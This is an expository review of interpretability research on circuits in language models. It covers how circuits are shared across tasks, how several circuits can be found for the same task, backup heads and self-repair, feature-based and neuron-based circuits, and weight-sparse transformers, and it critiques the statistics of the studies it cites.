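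One way to test whether shared heads do the same work in each task is to change only the question in the prompt. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about which of the points A, B and C are joined by arrows. They then asked either whether there was a path from A to C through B or whether an arrow led directly from A to C. They slightly changed an attention head's output and measured how later components responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the same change affected a later head more than twice as strongly with the second question as with the first.

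Mohapatra and Bassett also added a vector to the early activations of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B that made each model read a different fact, without changing the written instruction. The same later heads then responded to the new fact, so they could be carrying out a single procedure for looking up whichever fact is needed. But the way one head influenced the next changed. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted a later head's response using the relationship measured either in the current condition alone or as an average over both conditions. Compared with the average, using the current condition alone reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but by only 5.0% in Qwen. Two tasks can therefore share a head that works somewhat differently in each, and the size of the difference depends on the model.

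### Sharing components without sharing edges

Two circuits may have the same components but connect them differently. Ten components in a fixed order have 45 possible edges, so two circuits could each use all ten without sharing an edge. Li and Subramani would not detect this difference because they score units, not edges.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) used EAP-IG to select edges directly in five models with up to eight billion parameters. It covered ten tasks, including arithmetic and subject–verb agreement. Circuits for arithmetic were similar whether the prompt used digits or number words, but the circuit was different when the model had to spell out the same expression instead of calculating it. The ability a task required therefore explained circuit similarity better than its vocabulary did.

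Kisako and colleagues also tested whether the circuit for one task could support another by measuring its faithfulness on the second task. They conclude that the arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate, even when the linguistic task is to work out which words in a sentence belong together, which resembles deciding which part of an arithmetic expression to calculate first.

This can be compatible with the lack of specificity in component circuits, despite the apparent conflict, because the two studies used different tests. Kisako and colleagues tested whether keeping one task's circuit was enough for another task, while Li and Subramani tested whether removing a circuit harmed another task. If two tasks depend on the same MLP blocks but use different connections between them, removing the blocks harms both tasks, while keeping only one task's edges does not support the other.

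*Weight Patching* (2026), a study of instruction-following, found that six tasks showed the same general organisation, but their most important heads and neurons overlapped little. Restoring 2,000 neurons located for one task usually helped that task most and the others somewhat.

### Changing one behaviour without affecting others

Shared components matter when someone wants to change one behaviour without affecting the rest of the model. Li and Subramani warn that editing a weight matrix to change one fact may affect other tasks that use the same matrix. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, developed a method that edits facts by updating only the matrices inside a circuit found with EAP-IG. The edits changed the model's scores on two general benchmarks, MMLU and CSQA, by only 0.10% and 0.24%.

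These small side effects are compatible with the ablation results, because the method makes a limited adjustment to each matrix, whereas zero ablation deletes a component's entire output. Adjusting a component shared by many tasks may do little harm to those tasks, even if deleting its output would do a lot. The side effects are also weak evidence that the circuit isolates the edited fact, because ROME, an older editing method that doesn't restrict its changes to a discovered circuit, had small ones too. ROME changed the MMLU score less than the circuit-based method did, by 0.06%, but changed the CSQA score more, by 0.41%.

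## Different circuits for the same task

A model may contain several circuits that pass the same test under the same search settings, but a search returns only one, which researchers often call "the circuit" for the task. An early sign of multiple circuits was that models often keep working after researchers remove an important part. Part of the variety among Mahale's IOI circuits, however, came from changing the search settings.

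### Backup heads and self-repair

In the IOI circuit, the Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying when researchers ablate the three Name Mover Heads. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of recovery when they ablated important attention layers and later layers compensated. This recovery is called the Hydra effect or self-repair.

Self-repair makes ablation understate how much a component contributes. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference in a normal run. When an experimenter ablates it, backup heads add an extra 1.5, so the logit difference falls by only 0.5. A search that removes components with effects below 0.8 would delete the head. Self-repair might also explain why the two components with the largest direct effects in Chinchilla had much smaller total effects when patched.

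Ablation can also make a component look more important than it normally is. After the Name Mover Heads are ablated, removing a backup head significantly hurts performance, even though that head contributed little to the original output. Wang and colleagues note that this complicates the search for a complete mechanism, because ablating some components brings out a different structure.

Backup heads are consistent with the model having one main mechanism and some backup components. A stronger hypothesis is that an undamaged model contains several circuits that each perform the whole task. Counting these circuits would require testing every possible circuit, which is feasible only in very small networks.

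### Every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network that computes the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They ran every subgraph with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one input is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.3 counts as "true", and AND if only activations above 0.7 count. Both interpretations fit perfectly, and the choice between them affects how to interpret the neurons that follow. XOR can also be built in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". On average,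 each of the 85 circuits had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

Starting from the algorithm did not give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate variables. To test a match, they changed a variable in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

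When the experiment was repeated with larger networks, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. The median number of matches found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The counts are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

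By contrast, training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate. The number fell as the gates increased from one to four, then did not change significantly. A network that uses its neurons for several tasks probably has less spare capacity for alternatives. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so the toy results do not show whether they should have more alternatives or fewer.

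The counts also exaggerate the variety somewhat. The 85 circuits did not have to be minimal, so adding a harmless edge to one produces another that is counted separately. XOR is also an easy test to pass because it has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but even that network is far simpler than a language model.

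### Pushing circuits apart in GPT-2 small

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Its search method, DiscoGP, trains a mask over the edges, much as Edge Pruning does, but sets edges outside the circuit to zero instead of to values from a corrupted prompt. The result is a standalone circuit, which the paper calls a sheaf, in which only the circuit's own edges carry information to the output.

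To find a second circuit that differs from the first, they add a penalty for using the same edges. The search minimises

loss = fidelity + λ_s·sparsity + λ_c·completeness + λ_o·overlap

where each λ sets the weight of a term. The fidelity term is low when the circuit does the task, the sparsity term when it has few edges, and the completeness term when the rest of the model cannot do the task. The new term is

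overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e of the earlier circuit

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, l_e is the trainable number for edge e, and σ converts l_e to a value between 0 and 1 that acts like the probability of keeping the edge. The search can still reuse an edge, but only if it helps enough to outweigh the penalty.

For IOI, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. For grammar tests and Python documentation, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, with accuracies from 91% to 100%.

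Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to what one would expect by chance, but the numbers do not support this. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from 32,491 edges, would share on average

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges

with a standard deviation of about 6.5. The actual number, 96, is twice the average and more than seven standard deviations above it, even though the search penalised sharing. Without the penalty, two IOI circuits from different random starting points had an overlap of 18.5%. For circuits of about 1,000 edges, that means roughly 300 shared edges, or ten times the number expected by chance.

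The circuits still differ greatly, but mostly in how they connect components. Each contains about 70% of the graph's nodes, and their node overlap is 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets of the same sizes.

The two circuits also do not seem to be independent routes through the model. When Chen and colleagues removed only the smaller circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place, along with about 30,000 others. Either the larger circuit cannot work without the 96 shared edges, or the other edges interfere with it once the smaller circuit is gone.

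### Twenty circuits and eleven edges

Chen and colleagues then found 20 circuits for IOI with the penalty. The circuits had an average of 929 edges and an accuracy of 99.6%. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits, compared with 20 edges without the penalty. The researchers conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core.

The ratio of 11 edges common to all the circuits to 7,382 edges used by any of them is tiny partly because each added circuit can only shrink the first set and enlarge the second. A comparison with random circuits is more informative. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all twenty (the expected number is below 10⁻²⁶), and together they would use about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the real circuits. The searches therefore returned to the same edges far more often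 than chance would predict.

Those 11 edges also perform well as a standalone circuit, selecting the right name more than 90% of the time. They look a lot like a common core, at least for standalone circuits.

The other search methods also gave different circuits when the researchers changed details that should not matter. They changed only the order in which ACDC visits heads within a layer, and they changed the random seed for Edge Pruning and DiscoGP.

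| Search | Average edges | Edges in every run | Share of an average circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, interchange ablation | 353 | 174 | 49% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 14% |
| Edge Pruning, matching the full next-token distribution | 499 | 226 | 45% |
| Edge Pruning, matching the answer only | 320 | 35 | 11% |
| DiscoGP, no penalty | 987 | 20 | 2% |
| DiscoGP, with penalty | 929 | 11 | 1% |

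The fairest comparisons are between two versions of the same method. ACDC's circuits agree with each other much less under zero ablation than under interchange ablation, and Edge Pruning's agree much less when they only have to get the answer right than when they have to match the model's full output distribution. DiscoGP combines zero ablation with a loss based on the answer, so the low agreement among its circuits is not surprising. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the full distribution only makes circuits look stable, because it forces the search to keep edges unrelated to the task. That may be true of some edges, but a looser test also accepts more wrong circuits.

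Changing only the names in the prompts changed the circuit that EAP found, and larger circuits overlapped less. However, these circuits performed relatively poorly on IOI, so their differences are weak evidence about how many good circuits there are.

### Why many circuits could give the same answer

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect several circuits for the same task. Suppose four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to a logit difference. The first and last edges together add 5, and so do the middle two, so two circuits with no edge in common have the same effect. With thousands of edges, there are so many possible combinations that some must have nearly the same effect.

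The full argument has three steps:

1. Write down the effect of each edge on every output of interest, for every test prompt. This gives a list of D numbers per edge. If effects simply add, the effect of a circuit is the sum of the lists for its edges.
2. Divide the range of possible sums into small boxes of width δ. If no number on any list exceeds B in size, the sums for circuits with s edges fit into at most (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ boxes. If there are more circuits than boxes, two circuits must share a box, so their outputs differ by at most δ. If there are enough circuits per box, some pair in the same box must also have little overlap.
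3. Suppose the model's preferred answer leads every other by at least γ. Changing each logit by less than γ/2 cannot change which answer comes first, so a circuit that stays this close to the model gives the same answer.

Chen and colleagues assume, but do not derive, that the circuits are close to the full model. Sharing a box means only that two circuits behave like each other, so two circuits that are wrong in the same way would also share a box.

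The assumption that effects add is also doubtful here. It may hold for small changes to a network, but these circuits leave out about 97% of the edges. In both saturated attention and self-repair, the effect of one part depends on what else is present.

The counting step works only if the circuit has few numbers to match. GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁹³⁷ possible circuits with 1,000 edges. If δ is a tenth of the largest effect of any edge, this is enough to guarantee a matching pair for up to about 450 numbers, such as one logit difference for each of 450 prompts. Matching the full next-token distribution means matching 50,257 logits per prompt, so the guarantee fails even for a single prompt. Many matching circuits could still exist without the guarantee, but the calculation fits the Edge Pruning results, where circuits that had to match more of the output were more alike.

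### An IOI circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues searched all the subsets of the 11 common edges for the smallest circuit that still worked. They found one with only three edges, which chooses the right name 86.7% of the time:

input → first MLP block → value input of head 10.7 → output

It is surprising that head 10.7 can produce the right answer by itself, because it is one of the Negative Name Mover Heads and works against the right answer in the full model.

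The likely explanation is that the head no longer chooses where to attend. Only its value input receives an edge. Its query and key inputs carry zero, so every position gets the same attention score and the head attends equally to all of them. It then lowers the score of each name in proportion to how often the name occurs:

change in a name's logit ≈ −c · (occurrences of the name) / (number of tokens)

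In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. The circuit gets the answer by counting names. The head lowers the score of "John" about twice as much as that of "Mary", which leaves "Mary" ahead.

This explanation is an inference from the two papers, but a test by Wang and colleagues supports a key part of it. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP block, passed it through the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. This is almost the same path as the three edges. With the sign reversed, the name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, so the head suppresses whatever name it receives. The strength of the suppression, c, probably varies between names. If the head suppressed "Mary" more than twice as strongly as "John", the circuit would give the wrong answer, which could account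 for some of its errors. Mentioning Mary a second time in the prompt would test the explanation directly. The full model should still identify who is giving the drink, but the three-edge circuit should do little better than chance.

Chen and colleagues use the three edges to argue that no part of an IOI circuit is indispensable. They first report what happens when they remove the edges from the full model:

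| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

These results are hard to explain. The three edges form a single chain, so removing any one of them stops the signal along it. Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is gone, removing the edge into the head's value input could matter only through the few components that come after the head, yet accuracy falls from 99.8% to 31.6%. That is also well below chance, so the model would usually score the wrong name higher. Since the head normally lowers the right name's score, removing its output should raise accuracy. The table needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

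They also searched for circuits without the three edges. On the usual mix of prompts, no search found one with accuracy above 80%, and removing the three edges from circuits they had already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%. But when they searched separately on the two name orders, ABBA and BABA, they found sparse circuits that worked without these edges.

However, the separate searches use an easier task. If every prompt has the form ABBA, a circuit can succeed by always choosing the first name, without detecting that the other one is repeated. Such circuits would not show that the model has another way to perform IOI. For the mixed task, the three edges seem nearly indispensable to standalone circuits.

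### Finding a mechanism or building one

A mask trained with zero ablation may combine parts of the model into something new that happens to work, rather than show what the model does. In the three-edge circuit, head 10.7 appears to have nearly the opposite role from the one it has in the full model.

Setting activations to zero can mislead in simpler experiments too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model, that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital-city questions also had almost no effect, because they hardly changed from one question to the next. Later layers relied on a nearly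 constant signal from these neurons, which showed no sign of carrying information about the particular city.

Zero ablation also has a good argument in its favor, because it requires a circuit to supply all the information it uses. A circuit tested with interchange ablation can use whatever information the corrupted prompt shares with the clean one, without including the edges that produce it.

That makes it a strict test of what a set of edges can do, but it doesn't show what they do in a normal run. Training a mask adjusts over 32,000 numbers until the output is right, so the search has many ways to find new combinations. Chen and colleagues state that their alternative circuits are already present and active when the model operates normally. This is certainly true of the edges, but showing that it is true of the mechanisms would require checking that the heads in each circuit attend to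 the same words and write the same information as they do in the full model. It would also help to run the search on a copy of GPT-2 with scrambled weights. If the search found good circuits there too, finding them in the real model would be much weaker evidence that the model uses them.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" it should produce D. Each prompt contained five words, the target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again.

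The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands, plus a control set that mixed all four in proportion to their frequency. Words in different bands were matched for length, and all were in lower case. For each of these five conditions, the researchers ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using new words and prompts each time. This gave 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

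The circuits differed a lot. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, and pairs from different bands averaged 0.366. This gap is small but statistically reliable, and appeared in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common words.

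To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in only one condition and added them to the edges common to all five. They measured how much this improved accuracy on the band that the extra edges came from and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the edges' own band

In the largest model, the gain was 75.6 points on the edges' own band and 73.3 points on the others, so transfer efficiency was 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency was 81%, in the smallest model. Adding the same number of random edges gained only 1 to 3 points. The extra edges therefore help with copying in general and are not specialised for rare or common words.

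Swapping activations led to the same conclusion. In the four larger models, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the end of one prompt with the one from a prompt in another frequency band. At the best layer, the model gave the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

Whole circuits did not always transfer equally well. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges of the smaller ones. The pattern did not hold for subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger. Edges again transferred well between bands, with efficiencies of 94% to 99%.

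### A test with two real mechanisms

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query or ignore the prompt and give an answer memorised during training. Prompts that differed only in the cue could have different right answers.

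In six of the seven models that learned both rules, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. These ablations confirmed, before any circuit search, that the rules used different components.

| Comparison in the six models | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Two circuits for the same rule | 0.789 |
| Two circuits for different rules | 0.211 |
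| Chance level for circuits of these sizes | 0.141 |

Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, with a transfer efficiency of about −6%. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in tiny models where the separation is nearly complete, but it might miss a subtler difference in a large model. The circuits also do not distinguish between positions, so they could not show whether rare and common words use the same edge at different positions.

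### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

The result also depends on which edges an experimenter leaves uncorrupted when testing a circuit. Suppose head A sends its output to B, C and D, but the circuit includes only the edge from A to B. Edge-level evaluation keeps that edge and corrupts the other two. Source-level evaluation keeps all three because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit, so information also passes along two edges that the circuit does not include.

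Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level evaluation using the edges that appeared in all five conditions. In the largest model, these edges had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. A researcher who used source-level evaluation would think the common edges were nearly sufficient, when they were missing most of what the task needs.

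The 85 points apply to a deliberately incomplete set of edges. A complete circuit has less to gain from extra edges, so the figure isn't a good estimate of the usual error in published circuits. Source-level evaluation is reasonable for claims only about which components matter, but it is misleading as support for claims about particular connections.

### Alternative groups of neurons

Some experiments identify a group of neurons without tracing the connections between them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gave an example in 2026 using a riddle about *The Lion King*. To solve it, a model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then work out who killed his father. With 18 neurons removed, Qwen3-32B answered Simba instead of the correct answer, Scar.

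Yavuz studied how many neurons such a change requires, using similar questions and three models of one to two billion parameters. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the end of the prompt with those from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases, this made the intermediate answer (Simba) more likely than the final one (Scar), while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

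Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. Changing the answer rarely required all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because he chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results.

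Simple arithmetic could explain the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons can reverse it, and 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If the lead is 4, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases. The measured effects were close to additive, so this arithmetic may explain most of the pattern. A model with a smaller lead need not have more mechanisms, because fewer neurons can reverse it.

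### Is there a common core?

Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits for the same task do not share a core, while Bayat Makou and colleagues report a shared core that accounts for nearly all of the performance on the task. The two groups use different definitions, so their results are closer than their conclusions suggest.

Bayat Makou and colleagues emphasise a core of edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions. In the four models above 70 million parameters, this core recovers at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges that appear in all five conditions do much worse, recovering 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. If two edges are interchangeable, ACDC may keep one in some runs and the other in the rest, so neither appears in every circuit even though every circuit needs one of them.

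Chen and colleagues use the strictest possible definition, requiring an edge to appear in all 20 circuits. By that standard they still find 11 edges that achieve over 90% accuracy, so their core does better than the equivalent one for copying. But the scores are not directly comparable:

| | Chen and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | IOI | Copying a sequence |
| Correct if | The right name beats one wrong name | The right token beats every other token |
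| Accuracy from guessing | 50% | Almost 0% |
| Edges outside the circuit carry | Zero | Values from a corrupted prompt |
| Search | Trained mask with a penalty for shared edges | ACDC with no such penalty |

Each difference in the table could make the circuits found by Chen and colleagues more varied. Their searches avoid edges already found, and a choice between two names is easier to get right by an unusual route. Zero ablation also matters, since accuracy fell to near chance in the three largest models when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their own circuits with it. Chen and colleagues may therefore be finding edges that can do the task alone, and Bayat Makou and colleagues may be finding edges that carry task information while the rest of the model supplies a normal background.

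The variation between circuits could come from the search, from the existence of several equally good subgraphs, or from separate routes that the model uses. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider the first two well supported by their results and the third possible but unproven. Testing the third would require ablating several circuits for the same task, separately and together, in the full model. If two circuits were independent routes, the model should still perform the task mostly well without either one, but fail without both. The IOI circuits fail the first part of this test, since removing one reduces the model to chance performance.

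## Finer units and sparser models as remedies

Circuits may overlap across tasks, or vary from one search to the next, partly because attention heads and MLP blocks are coarse units. Researchers have tried to solve this by building circuits from features, neurons or small pieces of weight matrices. They have also trained models whose connections are sparse from the start.

### Circuits made of features

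Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used the features of sparse autoencoders as nodes. To score a feature, they compare its activation v on a clean prompt with its activation v′ on a corrupted one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the formula, which in the notation used so far is

score = (v − v′) · (average of ∂F/∂v over n points between v′ and v)

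where F is the metric. EAP-IG also averages gradients along a line, but it blends the two prompts, whereas here only the activation of one feature moves. Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 3 on "The parents" and 0 on "The parent". If the gradient of the logit difference averages 0.4 between those values, the feature scores 1.2. A threshold then decides which features to keep.

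An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation x exactly, so the method adds back the remainder as an error term e:

x = (the autoencoder's reconstruction) + e

The error terms keep the model's output exactly the same as it would be without any autoencoders. If the error terms were left out, the small errors of many autoencoders would accumulate and nearly destroy the model's performance. Each error term is also a node and enters the circuit if its score passes the threshold, but nobody can interpret it, as with the error nodes in attribution graphs.

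Error terms can also make a bad autoencoder look good, as *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out. A worse autoencoder leaves more of the activation in the error term. A circuit that includes the error term as a single node then needs fewer features to reach the same faithfulness, so it looks sparser. In the autoencoders that Li and Subramani used for Gemma-2-2B, the error term held 6% of the variance at the first layer and 53% at layer 22.

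In the best-known use of feature circuits, Marks and colleagues removed unwanted features from a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier therefore learned to rely on gender. They found the features that influenced its decision, and a person read examples of each to pick out those about gender. Ablating these features made the classifier much more accurate on data where gender and profession were unrelated, even though nobody had used such data to choose them.

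This application does not need a precise boundary. Extra features do no harm if the person reviewing them leaves them alone, and a missing feature matters only if it carries information about gender. Explaining how the classifier recognises a professor would require a more complete circuit.

Feature circuits take a lot of resources to build because the three autoencoders per layer in the original method usually have more parameters together than the model itself. The four-autoencoder version for Gemma 2 9B avoids much of this overhead and omits the error terms. On the Python dictionary task, integrated gradients never recovered half of the model's performance, while the trained mask did much better with the same number of features. Across ten masks trained with different penalties on size, the features in the smaller circuits nearly always appeared in the larger ones too. Changing the penalty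 therefore altered the circuit's size but mostly kept the same core features, at least with the dictionary and prompts held fixed.

### Splitting and absorption

Researchers choose the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, which is the list of features it learns. With a larger dictionary, training may replace one broad feature with several narrow ones. This feature splitting can change a circuit even if the model stays the same.

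Suppose a feature adds 0.12 to the logit difference on every prompt, which places it in the circuit because its average effect is above the threshold of 0.08. A larger dictionary splits it into three features, each active on a third of the prompts. Each still adds 0.12 when active, but its average effect is now 0.04, so all three fall below the threshold. Building a separate circuit for each prompt would keep them, but each would appear in only a third of the circuits, so a rule that keeps only features found in a majority of circuits would exclude all three.

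Another problem is absorption, in which a feature that seems to represent a general property, such as a word beginning with S, stays inactive on a few words that have the property. For example, it might not respond to "short" because a feature for that word already carries the first-letter information. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *A is for absorption*. When absorption occurs, a circuit for a spelling task would need both the general feature and various single-word features, and the general feature's label would not indicate the exceptions.

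Features can therefore separate mechanisms that share an MLP block, but the circuit's boundary then depends partly on how the dictionary was trained. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that when they increased transcoder dictionary size from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion, and the additional features were mostly splits of existing ones.

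However, splitting does not always make circuits less consistent. Li and Subramani compared dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer on three tasks in Gemma-2-2B. Consistency stayed the same for IOI and the multiple-choice colour task, and fell only slightly for addition.

### Features compared with neurons

Li and Subramani also repeated their consistency and specificity tests using features in Gemma-2-2B. They placed one autoencoder on the residual stream after each of the 26 layers and built the circuits with EAP-IG. The specificity gaps below are percentages of the model's baseline accuracy, averaged over the six tasks.

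| Unit | Units in the model | Average reuse | Specificity gap | Average size of a task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 234 | over 90% | −0.2% | about 20 |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| Features | 425,984 | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

Feature circuits are about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Most of the difference in consistency comes from addition, where reuse was 41% with features and 4% with neurons. Without addition, the averages would be about 13% and 10%.

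The feature circuits are ten times smaller, partly because of how the study selected units. A circuit for one prompt contains the top 10% of the units that receive a score. That is about 24,000 neurons but only 1,100 to 3,100 features, because most features are inactive on any given prompt. The useful finding is that removing 226 features does about as much damage as removing 2,242 neurons, although removing fewer neurons might do the same damage.

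IOI shows why consistency is hard to achieve with such fine units. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's highest-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The Gemma 2 9B circuits support this conclusion, because they contained many features for individual names. A name must stay in the residual stream until the end, so it needs a feature in every autoencoder along the way.

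This makes low consistency less of a defect than it appears. If "Mary" and "Alice" have separate features, a single mechanism for copying names will use different units for each name. A researcher would have to group features by role to recognise it as one mechanism.

### Neurons without a dictionary

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They use the activations of the neurons inside an MLP block, before a matrix mixes them together, whereas earlier comparisons used the block's output. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors keeping different information in different neurons. The output has no such preferred set of directions. They also score the neurons with RelP, which takes one backward pass, instead of integrated gradients, which takes ten.

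They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. The first change made circuits about a hundred times smaller. With the second, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all the behaviour, and ablating them removed almost all of it. Circuits made from autoencoder features were no sparser, and the neurons needed no extra training and had no error terms.

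Li and Subramani's low figures for neuron reuse do not contradict this. Their circuits for single prompts had about 24,000 neurons, most of which may matter little. Arora and colleagues instead averaged the scores over many similar prompts and kept only the highest-scoring neurons. Subject–verb agreement also involves only two cases, singular and plural, so the same neurons can work for every sentence.

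The connections between neurons are much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. A person could read descriptions of 200 neurons, but not a diagram with 100,000 edges.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their search found 257 neurons. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, which formed six groups much like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph. For five of the six groups, increasing or reducing the group's activity changed the model's answer as expected. In most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. These are good tests of the neurons' influence, but choosing 23 of 257 neurons by their descriptions leaves most of the circuit unexplained.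 The researchers accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily, and that better ways to group them are needed.

### Training models with few connections

Another approach is to train a model to have fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers to complete Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they keep falls gradually from 100% to about 0.1% in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

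The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance. They replaced each node outside the circuit with its average value. The nodes were individual neurons and channels, and each nonzero weight between them was an edge. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on its task.

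The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Even here, the circuit is still connected to the rest of the network. Its main parts have 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them. But a researcher could inspect all of the other 32, whereas in a dense model each neuron connects to every dimension of the residual stream. The boundary is less clear for harder tasks. A circuit that decides whether to close one or two brackets relies on six channels with 283 edges, and the simplified description leaves out another 59 nodes with 1,217 edges.

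That description still led to a useful prediction. The model estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. This happened in the complete sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. However, a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a weight that can be explained does not necessarily belong to one task.

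### The price of sparsity

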